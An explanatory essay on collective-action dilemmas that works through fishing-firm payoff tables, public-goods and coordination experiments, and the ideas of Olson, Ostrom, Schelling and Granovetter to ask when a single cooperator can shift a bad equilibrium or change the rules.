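# Collective-action dilemmas and whether one cooperator can change the game

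## How individually sensible choices produce a result nobody wants

A collective-action dilemma is a situation in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off than they could have been. Overfishing, air pollution and unpaid union dues are standard examples. This can happen without anyone being foolish or malicious. Each party can understand the situation, including the better outcome they are all missing, and still have good reason to act in a way that makes that outcome less likely.

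Researchers usually study such cases with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A "game" is any situation with two or more players, a set of options for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices.

### Two fishing firms

Suppose two firms fish the same bay. Each season, without seeing the other's decision, each firm either limits its catch to what the stock can bear or sends out every boat it has. Limiting the catch is the cooperative choice, the one that is better for the pair if both make it. Sending out every boat is defecting, which benefits the firm that does it and harms the other. In each cell of the table, the first number is Firm A's payoff and the second is Firm B's.

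| | Firm B cooperates | Firm B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Firm A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Firm B holds back, Firm A gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by overfishing. If B overfishes, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by overfishing. A player's *best reply* is the choice that gives it the most, given what the others do, so A's best reply is to defect in both cases. Game theorists call a choice *dominant* when it is the best reply whatever the others do. The table is symmetric, so defecting is dominant for B as well. Both firms overfish and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

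An *equilibrium* (in full, a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a set of choices, one per player, each of which is a best reply to the rest. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in the table. If both firms cooperate, either can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one cooperates, it can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, a firm that switches alone drops from 1 to 0, so neither has a reason to switch. An equilibrium is stable, but it isn't necessarily good for the players. Mutual defection is a *bad equilibrium*, meaning one that every player likes less than some other possible outcome.

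This game is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines it by the order of the payoffs, whatever their exact values. A player gets the most by defecting alone, less from mutual cooperation, less still from mutual defection, and the least by cooperating alone. Other orders give other games, such as the stag hunt and chicken, where a player's best choice depends on what the other player does.

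Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the Rand Corporation around 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story in which a prosecutor separately tempts two prisoners to confess. Flood and Dresher apparently took their game as evidence against the idea that equilibria are the natural solutions of games. When they had two colleagues play it a hundred times, the pair did not always defect. Nash replied that the result was not evidence of what would be rational in a single round.

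### Why seeing the problem does not remove it

Understanding their predicament is not enough to get the two firms out of it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, each player needs to know only its own payoffs to conclude that it should defect. Firm A does not have to guess what B wants or whether B is rational, so its decision does not depend on a guess that better information could correct.

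Even if the two owners shake hands on holding back because 3 each is better than 1 each, A still gains by overfishing. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B keeps its word, and 1 instead of 0 if B does not. With these numbers, trusting B even increases the temptation, since overfishing gains A 2 when B holds back and only 1 when B overfishes.

The dilemma can also arise between unselfish players, because the payoffs stand for whatever the players care about. For example, two charities that campaign against different diseases could bid for the same advertising space to help their own patients, and drive up the price until both had less to spend on treatment than if they had both bid less.

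One objection is that people who have shaken hands often do keep their word. The standard answer is that breaking a promise was never worth 5 to such people, so they were playing a different game. That answer is fair, but when applied after the fact it can explain away any behaviour. Experimenters therefore fix the payoffs in money, make sure that participants understand them, and observe what they choose.

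### Four people and a pot

Most real dilemmas involve more than two parties, and the usual model for them is the public-goods game. In the version that Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, put to 44 students in Zurich, each of four people holds 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 of a token to each of the four, whoever put it there. A player's payoff is therefore

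20 − (own gift) + 0.4 × (sum of all four gifts).

A player who gives away a token gives up 1 and gets 0.4 back, a net loss of 0.6. The other three players gain 1.2 between them, so the group as a whole gains 0.6. The dilemma arises because giving benefits the group but leaves the giver worse off. The next table compares giving everything with giving nothing when each of the other players also does one or the other.

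| Others who give all 20 | Payoff for giving all 20 | Payoff for giving nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

Giving nothing is better by 12 in every row, so it is the dominant strategy. If all four players give nothing, they finish with 20 each, or 80 in total. If they all give everything, they finish with 32 each, or 128 in total, which is 60 per cent more and the highest total the game allows. The same structure appears whenever a contributor gets back less than the contribution cost but the group as a whole gets more. With four players, this happens when each player receives between 0.25 and 1 for every unit contributed.

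Before playing, all 44 students correctly answered ten questions on how the payoffs worked. They played only once, so nobody had a reputation to protect. On average they gave 6.7 of their 20 tokens, which is well above the zero that theory predicts for people who care only about their own tokens, but far short of 20.

Fischbacher and colleagues then asked each student to fill in a schedule showing how much they would give for each whole-number average gift from the other three, from 0 to 20. The schedule determined the actual gift of one randomly chosen member of each group, so a careless answer could cost money.

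*Conditional cooperation* means cooperating if, or for as long as, enough others do. In the experiment, a conditional cooperator's schedule rises with the gifts of the others. *Unilateral cooperation* means cooperating without any assurance that others will, and without making it depend on what they do, so its schedule would be flat and high. Half the students (22) turned in rising schedules, though only four of them matched the others exactly and most of the rest gave somewhat less. Thirteen wrote zero in every line. Six gave more as the others gave more, up to about half the endowment, and then less. None of the 44 committed to a large gift regardless of what the others gave, and the closest was one student who would give one token whatever happened.

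The sample was small, drawn from first-year students in one city, and a laboratory pot is a crude model of a fishery. Still, the result suggests that a large share of people will respond to a cooperator but very few will cooperate alone. In this game, a player who gives everything while the other three give nothing ends up with 8 tokens, and the others have 28 each.

### Large groups, pastures and fisheries

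In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, contrary to what social scientists had long assumed. A higher wage won by a union, or a tariff won by a lobby, benefits everyone in the group, including those who paid nothing towards it. A self-interested member of a large group will therefore let others pay, and Olson held that this is so "even when there is unanimous agreement in a group about the common good".

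He thought the problem gets worse as a group grows, partly because the person who acts gets back a smaller fraction of the benefit. If the pot still turned each token into 1.6 but divided the proceeds among 160 people, a giver would get back a hundredth of a token instead of 0.4. He also thought a larger group is less likely to have a few members who gain enough to provide the benefit for everyone, and that its members are harder to find, persuade and organise.

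Olson called a small group "privileged" if at least one member gains so much from the common good that it would pay for all of it alone. A firm with nine-tenths of the boats in a bay might restock the bay at its own expense. Going first is no sacrifice for that firm because it is the firm's best reply, and the smaller firms enjoy the fish for free. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. In medium-sized groups, members notice one another's conduct and may react to it, and Olson declined to predict the result. In large groups, he argued, only a "selective incentive" will work, meaning a reward or penalty that depends on whether the individual contributes. If the harbour authority charged 3 to any firm that overfished, holding back would become the dominant choice, because defecting alone would be worth 2 instead of 5 and mutual defection −2 each instead of 1.

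The claim about size is strongest when more people must share a fixed benefit. If each token still paid 0.4 to every member of a larger group, giving would cost the giver no more and be worth far more to the rest. Brennan and Brooks make a related argument, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that on a realistic account of public goods the incentive to defect does not depend on the number of players. *Conditional cooperation and group size*, a laboratory study that put the same participants into groups of different sizes, found the same share of conditional cooperators in large groups as in small ones.

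Three years after Olson's book, the ecologist Garrett Hardin published "The Tragedy of the Commons" in *Science*. The article gave the problem its best-known image, a pasture open to all herdsmen. Each extra cow brings its owner the full income from that cow, while all the herdsmen share the damage to the grass, so each keeps adding cows until the pasture fails. The pasture differs from the pot because restraint mostly benefits the people who go on grazing, and because the ideal is not for everyone to abstain, since a pasture without cows feeds nobody. But each herdsman faces the same incentive as with the pot. The magazine Distillations gives the example of Newfoundland, where the cod stock collapsed and did not recover after fishing stopped. The collapse and closure put 30,000 people out of work in a province of about half a million.

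Hardin wrote as though ruin were certain. In a later text on the website of The Garrett Hardin Society, he said his biggest mistake was leaving out the word "unmanaged" before "commons". This is a major omission because many commons are managed, often by the people who use them.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent her career studying such cases. Olson's argument, she recalls, became known as the "zero contribution thesis", and her evidence counts against it as a general law. She and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies to find those with comparable information on users, rules and the state of the resource. Of 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well, a better record than the government-run systems had in the same collection. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had worked out informal rules about who could fish where and how, while the other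 11 had no organisation. The proportions are weak evidence of how often commons succeed worldwide, because researchers chose which places to write about, but they do show that success is possible and not rare.

Ostrom found no single rule that worked everywhere, but the arrangements that lasted tended to share several features: clear limits on who may use the resource, a say for users in changing the rules, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that start light and grow with repeated offences. In laboratory versions of the commons, strangers who could not communicate took even more than the equilibrium predicted. They took less when they could talk, even though nothing enforced their agreements. The handshake between the two fishing firms may therefore be more effective among actual people than the table implies, presumably because many people dislike breaking their word.

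### What one cooperator could change

Most of Ostrom's successes came from users changing the situation together. A harder case is a party that acts first and alone. Suppose both firms are overfishing and Firm A calls in half its boats. A's payoff falls from 1 to 0 and B's rises from 1 to 5. The total rises from 2 to 5, but only B benefits. The incentives are unchanged, since B's best reply is still to overfish and A would still gain by sending its boats back out.

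One cooperator might change more than that in two ways. In a game without a dominant choice, a cooperator can change the others' best replies without changing any number in the table. The cooperator's step can also change the game itself, meaning its rules: who plays, what each player can do and know, the order in which they move, and what each outcome is worth to each player. For example, Firm A might sell half its boats and so lose the option of overfishing, offer B money for holding back, or persuade the harbour authority to bring in the charge of 3. B would then be choosing from a different table, and whether overfishing was still its best choice would have to be worked out again from the new numbers.

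## Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken: what one cooperator changes in each

Small changes to the payoffs in the fishing table can remove the dominant choice. Firm B's best reply then depends on what Firm A does, so a lone cooperator can influence B without offering it anything. The next table shows a firm's payoff in each of the four situations, for the original game and two variants.

| | Defecting alone | Both cooperate | Both defect | Cooperating alone |
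|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Stag hunt** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Chicken** | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Lowering the reward for defecting alone from 5 to 2 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a *stag hunt*. This could happen if buyers in the port pay little for a glut of fish. Mutual cooperation is now the best outcome for each firm, followed by defecting alone, mutual defection and cooperating alone. Each firm does best by matching what the other does, so both holding back and both overfishing are equilibria, though each firm prefers the first. The name comes from a scene in Rousseau's work of 1755, which Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, retells with some added detail. Hunters can bring down a stag only if they all work at it, but each can catch rabbits alone.

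Swapping the 0 and the 1 in the original game gives *chicken*. Two full fleets now ruin the fishery and earn nothing, while a firm that holds back beside an overfisher still earns 1. Each firm ranks defecting alone first, then mutual cooperation, cooperating alone and mutual defection. Each does best by doing the opposite of the other, as when two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. In either equilibrium one firm holds back and the other overfishes, and each firm would rather be the one that overfishes.

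### What a known cooperator does to the other firm

Suppose Firm A will hold back whatever happens, and Firm B knows this. In the prisoner's dilemma, B overfishes, as it would have done anyway, and A gets 0. In the stag hunt, B gets 3 by holding back and only 2 by overfishing, so it holds back and A also gets 3. B would have overfished if it had expected A to, so A's restraint changed B's choice without any payment, threat or new rule.

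In chicken, if B knows that A will hold back, it gets 5 by overfishing and 3 by holding back, so it overfishes. B does the same in the prisoner's dilemma, but in chicken it would have held back if it had expected A to overfish, so A's known restraint leads B to overfish. A's restraint may still be sensible, because it prevents the worst outcome. If both firms are overfishing and A calls in its boats, A's payoff rises from 0 to 1 and B's from 0 to 5.

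Usually B will be unsure what A is going to do. Let *p* be the probability, in B's estimation, that A will hold back. B's expected gain from holding back instead of overfishing is then:

- −1 − *p* in the prisoner's dilemma
- 2*p* − 1 in the stag hunt
- 1 − 3*p* in chicken

If A cooperates with probability *p*, B's expected gain from cooperating rather than defecting is negative for every *p* in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt it becomes positive once *p* exceeds one half. In chicken it starts positive and becomes negative once *p* exceeds one third. Evidence that A will cooperate therefore pushes B towards cooperation in a stag hunt and away from it in chicken, so it matters which game describes a real rivalry. People also dispute which game describes the rivalry between AI developers.

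Promising to cooperate does not always make A a *known* cooperator. In the stag hunt table, if A overfishes, it gets 2 when B holds back and 1 when B overfishes too, so A wants B to hold back even if A itself plans to overfish. A would therefore promise restraint whatever it planned to do, and B has some reason to doubt the promise. B no longer has that reason if it can see A's boats tied up before it decides.

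### How much confidence a stag hunt requires

The threshold of one half comes from comparing two expected payoffs. Holding back gives B 3 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. Overfishing gives it 2 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise. Holding back is better when

3*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 1/2.

The threshold depends on the losses from two possible mistakes. A firm that cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 1, and a firm that defects against a cooperator gets 2 instead of 3, so each mistake loses 1. The required probability is the loss from cooperating alone divided by the sum of the two losses, here 1/(1 + 1). If defecting alone paid 2.5, the second loss would shrink to 0.5 and B would need to be more than two-thirds sure that A would cooperate. If cooperating alone paid −3 in the original stag hunt, B would need to be more than four-fifths sure. In both cases, mutual cooperation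 would remain both firms' preferred outcome.

In a symmetric two-player stag hunt, the *risk-dominant* equilibrium is the one whose choice pays more when the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If the threshold is one half, neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. If it is higher, mutual defection is risk-dominant, even though mutual cooperation is *payoff-dominant*, meaning that both players prefer it. Crawford explains that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory of equilibrium selection gives payoff dominance priority over risk dominance. But a player who cannot be sure that the other follows this theory still risks cooperating alone.

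### Hockey helmets and Schelling's two curves

In larger groups, the best reply may depend on how many others cooperate. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such choices in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). He began with a *Newsweek* report about Teddy Green, an ice-hockey player who had suffered a serious head injury from a stick. Most players still went without helmets, some out of vanity, many because they believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others because they feared ridicule. One player called it foolish to go without a helmet but said he did so "because the other guys don't". He added that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind. Don Awrey reportedly said he would start wearing one whatever anybody thought, but Schelling notes that television viewers in Boston knew he did not.

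According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), hockey players who choose to skate without helmets almost always favour a helmet rule in secret ballots. These choices are consistent because a player on the ice decides only whether to wear a helmet himself, given what everyone else wears, while the ballot decides whether everyone wears one or nobody does. Likewise, each firm in the original fishing table would overfish but would also vote to ban overfishing, since the ban would raise its payoff from 1 to 3. Schelling adds that a rule can change what a helmet means. A player who wears one voluntarily may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the helmet he needs in order to bat.

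Schelling represents such situations with two curves, which show a person's payoffs for cooperating and for defecting as the number of other cooperators grows. In his many-person prisoner's dilemma, both curves rise because everyone benefits when others cooperate, but the defection curve is always higher. In the four-person pot from the Zurich experiment, for example, each additional giver raises everyone else's payoff by 8, but defecting always yields 12 more than cooperating.

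A group of cooperators may still do better than if everybody defected. Schelling uses *k* for the smallest number of people who can gain by cooperating even if everyone else defects. In the pot, universal defection leaves each player with 20. Two givers would get 16 each, but three would get 24 each, so *k* is 3. The remaining player would get 44 without giving anything. The coalition is unstable unless something holds it together, because any of its three members could get 36 by withdrawing while the other two continued to give. Schelling defines a many-person prisoner's dilemma as having *k* greater than 1, so a lone cooperator always ends up worse off than under universal defection.

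The size of *k* depends on the situation. If whalers want a lighthouse, they need only enough contributors to make each share worth paying, however many other ships use the light. Restraint in whaling is harder, because enough unrestrained whalers can make it worthless for any number of others to hold back. Schelling also imagines a harbour that clogs when more than 40 vessels operate. If 90 of 100 owners each operated a third of the time, 30 of their vessels would be active at once, which makes 40 with the other 10. With 120 owners, all of them would have to do the same.

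### When enough cooperators change the best reply

The curves can also cross. Suppose each of ten fishing firms gets 3*m* if it holds back and 11 + *m* if it overfishes, where *m* is the number of other firms that hold back.

| Other firms holding back | Payoff for holding back | Payoff for overfishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 4 | 12 | 15 |
| 5 | 15 | 16 |
| 6 | 18 | 17 |
| 9 | 27 | 20 |

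This is a stag hunt with ten players. If all the firms overfish, each gets 11. Five firms can gain by agreeing to hold back, because each of them would get 12. But no outsider would join them, since it would get 16 by overfishing and only 15 by holding back. With six firms in the coalition, a seventh would get 18 by joining and 17 by staying out. The others would then have the same incentive to join, until all ten were holding back and getting 27 each. Nobody would need to enforce the agreement at that point, because a firm that left would fall to 20.

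The coalition needs some discipline at the start, because until the seventh firm joins, each of the six members would gain 1 by leaving. The effect of holding back also depends on when a firm does it. The first firm to hold back alone loses 11 and persuades no others, while the sixth can set off a process that brings in all the rest.

Schelling points out that such a game may differ from a many-person prisoner's dilemma only in the size of the population. If the bay had six firms with the same payoff formulas, a firm would never see more than five others holding back, so overfishing would always be its best reply. Five firms could still gain by forming a coalition, but they could not change the sixth firm's best reply. Adding people does not always create a good equilibrium, however. In the pot the two curves are parallel, so extending them would never make them cross.

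The choice to wear a helmet could be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. If a helmet always makes a player less effective, and this matters more to him than his safety, going without is dominant. If the main deterrent is ridicule, and the ridicule fades as more players wear helmets, a large enough group could make wearing one the best reply. The player's remark that he went without because the others did fits both explanations.

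In the many-player version of chicken, the curves cross in the opposite direction, so cooperating is the better choice when few others cooperate and the worse choice when many do. Schelling's example is carrying a tow cable in the car. Two cars need only one cable, so a driver has less reason to buy one when most other drivers carry them. The population can settle with some people cooperating and others relying on them. An additional cooperator makes everyone else better off but may lead an existing cooperator to stop, which cancels the improvement.

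Organising individuals into groups can change the game again. If the pot paid each player 0.6 for every token in it, a single giver would still lose 0.4 per token. But if two players jointly decided to give one token each, both would receive 1.2, so giving would be dominant for the pair. At the original rate of 0.4, each would receive only 0.8, and defecting would still be dominant for the pair. Schelling shows that, depending on the payoff curves, two equal blocs can also end up in a game where each wants to match the other, or one where each wants to do the opposite. So knowing what individuals would do separately is not enough to predict what their unions, companies or governments will do.

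### When one person decides whether a cascade runs

Schelling's simplest model gives everyone the same payoffs. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter examined what happens when people differ. He defined a person's *threshold* as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will too. This is the point where the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. For example, Granovetter expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds for joining a strike than tenured ones, because untenured teachers are at greater risk in a small strike.

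His main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0 and will start alone. Another has a threshold of 1, another has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 take part.

Replacing the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2 raises the average threshold only from 49.50 to 49.51, but it leaves one rioter and 99 bystanders, because nobody is willing to act second. If an outsider broke another window, the two people with threshold 2 would join and the riot would spread through the whole crowd. An observer who saw only the outcomes might think that one crowd was full of radicals and the other full of peaceful citizens, although 99 of the 100 people were the same.

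The general calculation uses *F*(*x*), the share of the population whose threshold is at most *x*. If a share *r* has acted at one moment, a share *F*(*r*) will have acted at the next. The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. An early actor's effect therefore depends on how many people have thresholds just above the current level of participation, not on how sympathetic the average person is.

The same calculation applies to cooperation if people will cooperate once enough others do. But a person for whom defection is dominant will defect however many others cooperate, so a cooperator cannot start a cascade among such people. The conditional cooperators in Zurich did respond to others' contributions, even though keeping the tokens paid more. But most of them gave somewhat less than the others did, so in a chain of people like them, contributions would shrink slightly at each step.

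### An experiment on weakest links

Even when cooperation is an equilibrium, people may fail to reach it. In a set of experiments that Crawford describes in detail, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied what economists call a weakest-link game, because the lowest contribution determines what the group achieves. Groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking to one another. A student's payoff in dollars for each round was

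0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose an effort of 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned $0.10. All seven outcomes in which everyone chose the same effort were equilibria, and the one in which everyone chose 7 was the best for every student.

The students' first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72 per cent were choosing the lowest effort. The experimenters then made effort free, so that a high choice carried no risk. In the first round after this change, 84 per cent chose 7, and by the fifth round 96 per cent did. When the original costs returned, 84 per cent dropped to the lowest effort within five rounds. The students seem to have understood the payoffs, but they could not rely on everyone else to choose high effort.

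A simplified calculation shows why. If the only choices are 7 and 1, a student should choose 7 only if the probability that all the others will choose 7 is at least one half. This threshold is the same in both groups because the dollar payoffs for each combination of own effort and lowest effort are the same. With one partner, the student must be at least 50 per cent sure of that partner. With 15 others who decide independently, the student must be at least about 95.5 per cent sure of each one, because 0.955 to the 15th power is about one half.

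The results for pairs fit this explanation, at least in part. When the same two students stayed together, 90 per cent reached the highest effort within seven rounds, but effort showed no clear trend when students changed partners every round. Stable pairs also had the advantage that a student could choose a high effort in the hope of influencing the same partner later. In a similar game, Di Girolamo (2015) found that groups of three coordinated more successfully than groups of six.

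The collapse in the large groups also depended on the rule that the lowest effort counts. Van Huyck and colleagues ran other experiments in which groups of nine had payoffs based on the median effort, which one unusually low choice could barely affect. These groups usually settled at the median effort of their first round instead of falling to the lowest effort. Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri (2008), in *Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking*, analysed the first choices in both kinds of game and found that payoff dominance usually explained them better than risk dominance did. Many students therefore seem to have started by aiming for the outcome that was best for everyone, and those in the large weakest-link groups learned to stop.

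Suppose one student in a group of 16 keeps choosing 7 after the other 15 have fallen to 1. The lowest effort is still 1, so that student earns $0.10 instead of $0.70 and nobody else earns any more. In a pair, if one student is sure to choose 7, the other's best reply is also 7. Both games are stag hunts, but a single cooperator can secure the good equilibrium only in the pair.

### An experiment on committed minorities

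The results are more encouraging for minorities when success does not require everyone to change at once. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested whether a small group could replace a convention that a larger group had already adopted. They randomly assigned participants to ten online groups of about 20 people. Participants had to coordinate on a name, and their only reason to use the established one was that others used it. The researchers added confederates, who worked for them and consistently promoted a different name, and varied the share of confederates from group to group.

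Small minorities of confederates failed to change the convention, but those that reached a critical size consistently overturned it. Psych Safety, a website that summarises research on groups, puts the critical share at roughly a quarter, or about five people in a group of 20. One would expect it to be half if everyone knew exactly how many people used each name and chose the more common one. The share may have been lower because participants reacted to the people they had met recently, and each person who changed then made the new name more common. This result is for one kind of convention and should not be treated as a general law of social change.

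Both experiments tested whether people could move from one equilibrium to another. In the weakest-link game, a student who expected everyone else to choose 7 earned the most by choosing 7 too. In the naming game, a participant who expected others to use the new name did best to use it as well. A one-shot prisoner's dilemma has no cooperative equilibrium, so neither experiment shows that a minority can overturn it. A minority might still influence people who care about fairness or dislike taking advantage of others, but showing this would require an experiment in which each person still gained by defecting after others had cooperated, as in the four-person pot.

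## Settling into a bad equilibrium versus changing the rules

A group in the worse equilibrium of a stag hunt can move to a better one without changing the rules, because the payoff table already contains it. A prisoner's dilemma has no better equilibrium to move to, so somebody has to change the table first. Listing the game's players, options, information, order of moves and payoffs helps show whether a cooperator has changed the rules. A cooperator who chooses a different option from the list is still playing the same game, and changes the rules only by altering an item on the list.

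The test is whether another player's best reply changes after the act. If it doesn't, the act has given that player no new reason to change what it does. If it does, the player may simply expect the others to behave differently, in which case it would have made the same choice before the act given the same expectations. But if it chooses differently while its expectations are the same, its payoffs or options must have changed. In the stag hunt, Firm B holds back once it sees Firm A's boats tied up, but it would have held back last season too if it had been sure A would, so only its beliefs have changed. Under the harbour authority's charge of 3 for overfishing, B holds back whatever it expects of A, because its payoffs have changed.

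Changing a rule does not always change a player's best reply. In the original fishing table, a firm gains 2 by overfishing if the other firm holds back and 1 if the other firm overfishes, so a charge on overfishing changes the firm's best reply only if it is large enough.

| Charge for overfishing | Best reply if the other holds back | Best reply if the other overfishes | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|
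| Below 1 | Overfish | Overfish | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Between 1 and 2 | Overfish | Hold back | Chicken |
| Above 2 | Hold back | Hold back | Holding back is dominant |

With a charge of 1.5, one firm would overfish and get 3.5 while the other would hold back and get 0, so each would want to be the one that overfishes.

### Five things a fishing firm might do

A firm that *fishes less* chooses an option the game already included. In the prisoner's dilemma this doesn't change B's best reply, and in the other two games it matters only if B comes to expect it. Whether A has changed the game is less clear over several seasons, because the fish A leaves breed and each of B's boats catches more the following year. If the payoff table covers a single season, A has changed the next season's payoffs and may have made overfishing more tempting. But A has only made a move within the game if the model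 covers ten seasons and includes the breeding.

By *publishing its catch*, A changes what B knows, and if it publishes before B decides, it also changes the order of moves. The payoffs stay the same, so this change of rules works only through B's beliefs. In the prisoner's dilemma, B overfishes whatever A publishes. In the stag hunt, B matches what A has done, so A does best by holding back, which earns it 3, while overfishing earns it 1. In chicken, publishing works against restraint, because if A can show that its whole fleet is out, B does best by holding back, and A gets 5.

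*Giving away cleaner gear*, such as nets that let young fish escape, adds an option for B. Suppose the nets also save fuel, which raises B's payoff from holding back by 2.5. If A holds back, B now gets 5.5 by holding back and 5 by overfishing. If A overfishes, those payoffs are 2.5 and 1. Holding back is therefore dominant for B. If the nets raised the payoff by only 0.5, overfishing would still be dominant, and B would have no reason to use them.

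*Lobbying for a quota* doesn't change the fishing game until the quota passes, and perhaps not even then, because a quota changes B's payoffs only if exceeding it has consequences for B. Hindriks and Guala (2014), in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, mention a French law of 1799 that forbade women to wear trousers. Ten ministers proposed repealing it in 2010, long after anyone had tried to apply it.

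A firm that scraps its boats and leaves the trade removes a player from the game. In a bay with two firms, the remaining firm then bears all the damage from its own overfishing, so it may limit its catch for its own sake. But if the departing firm sells its boats to a newcomer that sends them all out, only the player has changed. Selling can be worse than staying. In the ten-firm stag hunt, holding back is a firm's best reply only if at least six others do it. Suppose seven firms are holding back and one of them sells to a newcomer that overfishes. Each of the other six now has only five others holding back, so its best reply is to overfish again.

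### One equilibrium or two

A quick way to tell whether a group needs new rules or only new expectations is to imagine that everyone is already cooperating. If each player would want to continue, the good outcome is an equilibrium and the group only has to reach it. If players would rather switch back, the group needs new rules.

This also affects how long a remedy must last. Suppose the harbour authority charges 3 for overfishing for one season and then stops. In the stag hunt, both firms can go on holding back as long as each expects the other to, but in the prisoner's dilemma, overfishing becomes more profitable again as soon as the charge ends. A temporary measure may not be enough even where a good equilibrium exists. Van Huyck's students, for example, abandoned high effort soon after it stopped being free.

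Popular writing on collective action often treats the two situations as one. In *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) uses Moloch, a name from an Allen Ginsberg poem, for the force that seems to keep people in systems they all hate. He describes "multipolar traps", in which competitors can gain an edge by sacrificing something they value. Those who refuse fall behind, and once everyone has made the sacrifice, nobody has an edge and the thing they valued is gone.

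One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each one costs every farm $1 a month. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm runs a filter, each earns $700, and if none does, each earns nothing. A farm that switches off its filter saves $300 and loses $1, whatever the other farms do, so the only equilibrium is the one where no farm runs a filter, even if the owners trust each other.

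Another example is an imaginary country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and all citizens must unite to kill anyone who disobeys or fails to enforce the rule. Everybody hates the rule but complies out of fear of the others. The country is in the worse of two equilibria. If people all came to expect that nobody would enforce the rule, they could stop, and nobody would have a reason to start again.

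Alexander concludes that in both cases the solution is easy to see from outside the system but out of reach from within it. This is right for a lone farm on the lake but too pessimistic for the country, although anyone there who defied the rule before expectations had shifted would be killed. His general remedy, agreements plus a means of enforcing them, also fits the lake better. The country already has plenty of enforcement, which is what keeps the shocks going. Alexander sorts his examples by how intense the competition is, but that doesn't determine whether a better equilibrium exists. A mild competition can have a single bad equilibrium, and a deadly one can have a good equilibrium that nobody has reached.

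*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, calls it too pessimistic because Alexander seems to assume that people are 100 per cent selfish, when 95 per cent would be more accurate. This could mean that each farm's owner gives the other farms' money 5 per cent of the weight of their own. Switching off a filter gains the owner $299 and costs the others $999 in total, which the owner would count as about $50. The owner would therefore still switch it off, unless the weight were above about 30 per cent. A little kindness can remove a dilemma only when the harm to others is many times the private gain.

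Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, separates the cases more carefully in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He isn't surprised that people fail to escape the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one equilibrium, but he is frustrated when a group stays in one equilibrium while a better one is available. His example is a classified-ads site better than Craigslist. If all the buyers and sellers moved to it at once, they would stay, but the first to move alone would find nobody to trade with. He describes academic journals similarly. Scientists send their best work to prestigious journals because hiring committees value them, and the committees value them because the best work appears there. In a few cases, an entire editorial board has resigned and started a new journal, and the field has followed.

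Yudkowsky blurs the distinction when he discusses professions that get regulators to protect them from competition. He calls this a commons problem, and therefore a coordination problem, the same label he gives to Craigslist. Every citizen would benefit from better regulation, but none would gain enough to justify spending years watching the regulator. Even if all citizens agreed to keep watch, each would still do better by leaving the work to the others.

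### Who pays for the rule

The citizens' problem is a *second-order dilemma*, a dilemma over who takes on the burden of making and enforcing a rule that would solve the original dilemma. Suppose the four players with the common pot could hire a referee who makes everyone give all 20 tokens. Each player would then finish with 32 tokens instead of 20.

If the referee costs 16 tokens, a player who pays alone finishes with 16, which is less than the 20 each player gets without a referee. If all four pay 4 each, they finish with 28 each. If the referee leaves when the money falls short, nobody gains by dropping out, because they would be back to 20. Hiring the referee is therefore a kind of stag hunt, although the pot itself is a prisoner's dilemma. If the referee costs only 8, a single player can pay the whole fee and still finish with 24, while the others get 32. This is closer to chicken, because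 each player would pay if nobody else did but would rather someone else paid. If each token bought slightly stricter refereeing, paying could be a prisoner's dilemma as well. So the second-order dilemma can be easier to solve than the first, depending on what enforcement costs and whether partial funding buys partial enforcement.

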